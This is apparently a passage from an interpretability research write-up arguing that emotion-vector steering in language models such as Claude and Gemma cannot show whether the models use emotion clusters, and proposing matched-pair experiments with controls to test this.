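Steering shows what happens when a direction is unusually active, which may differ from what the direction does normally. Adding a steering vector half as long as a typical activation could have effects that ordinary changes in emotion do not. A complementary test is to remove the activity along a vector and see whether the behaviour weakens. Hollowell proposes both steering and removal for Gemma because all the evidence from that model is so far observational.

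### Why steering does not test the clusters

The steering results show that individual emotion vectors can affect behaviour, but not that Claude uses the groups in the matrix. One reason is that all 35 results could depend on a single direction. Suppose the preference for an activity depends on the activation's position along one direction, g, which roughly follows how pleasant the activity is. Adding a small multiple α of an emotion vector v would then change the preference by

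α (v · g)

Only the component of v along g affects the score. "Blissful" would raise the score, "hostile" would lower it, and the 35 effects could closely match the earlier correlations. But the difference between anger and fear, both unpleasant, might not affect the score at all. Because the experiment gives only one number for each emotion, it cannot distinguish a model that uses ten emotion groups from one that uses only pleasantness.

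Finding that similar emotion vectors have similar effects would not show that the network uses the groups in the matrix, because vectors that are close together must have similar effects as long as those effects are roughly linear. If v and u both have length 1 and a cosine of c, the distance between them is √(2 − 2c). The cosine of "afraid" and "scared" in Gemma is 0.987, so the vectors are only 0.16 apart. Their effects on any output could then differ by at most 16% of the largest effect that a vector of that length can have, whether or not the network uses a fear group.

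An experiment on the clusters therefore has to compare pairs of emotions with the same cosine. It could work like this:

1. Find the clusters using half of the stories, and compute the vectors for steering from the other half.
2. Steer the model gently with each emotion vector on many neutral prompts, and record how the probabilities of 1,000 possible next words change.
3. Correlate these lists of changes for every pair of emotions, which gives a similarity matrix of effects.
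4. Match each pair from the same cluster with a pair from different clusters that has the same cosine and similar differences in valence and arousal.
5. Check whether the pairs from the same cluster have more similar effects than their matches do.

If the clusters are only convenient divisions of a continuous range, the matched pairs should have equally similar effects. If the network treats each cluster as a group, emotions in the same cluster should have more similar effects than their cosine similarity predicts. A few unusual emotions could produce a difference by chance, so the researcher should repeat the comparison with the emotions divided into other groups of the same sizes.

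Anger and fear would be a good pair of groups for a second test, because both are unpleasant and intense. For each emotion e in a cluster C, a researcher can split the vector into

v(e) = a(e) + g(C) + r(e)

where a(e) is the part that follows valence and arousal, g(C) is the average of what remains for the whole cluster, and r(e) is specific to the emotion. In stories about an angry character, the researcher would add g(fear) − g(anger) to the activations and let the model continue. If the model uses this distinction, characters who would have attacked should more often retreat, while the story remains about as unpleasant and intense as before.

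The test needs several controls:

- A random vector of the same length shows how much any disturbance changes the stories.
- Swapping mock groups, made by mixing anger and fear words, shows whether the real grouping matters.
- Computing g(anger) from half of the anger words and testing it on stories about the other half shows whether the effect extends to the whole group.

Even if the swap worked, it would not show that anger and fear have a sharp boundary. To look for one, the researcher could move the activations in small, equal steps from "furious" to "terrified" and record the probability of a retreat at each step. A boundary would produce a sudden change in that probability. But probabilities often follow an S-shaped curve when a model chooses between two options, so a steep change could come from the choice itself. To see how steep a change to expect without a boundary, the researcher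 could repeat the test on paths of the same length between two emotions in one cluster, with an equally clear choice between two continuations.

The matrix may also miss the groups that matter for behaviour. In the 24 fine-tuned copies of Qwen, only one of six behavioural groups of traits appeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) warn that interventions usually target directions that clustering or principal components have already found, so they can confirm those directions while missing weaker ones. Strong interventions can also overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute. A researcher could reduce this risk by starting from the matrix of effects, clustering the emotions by how they change the model's output, and then looking for activity that the emotions in each cluster share.
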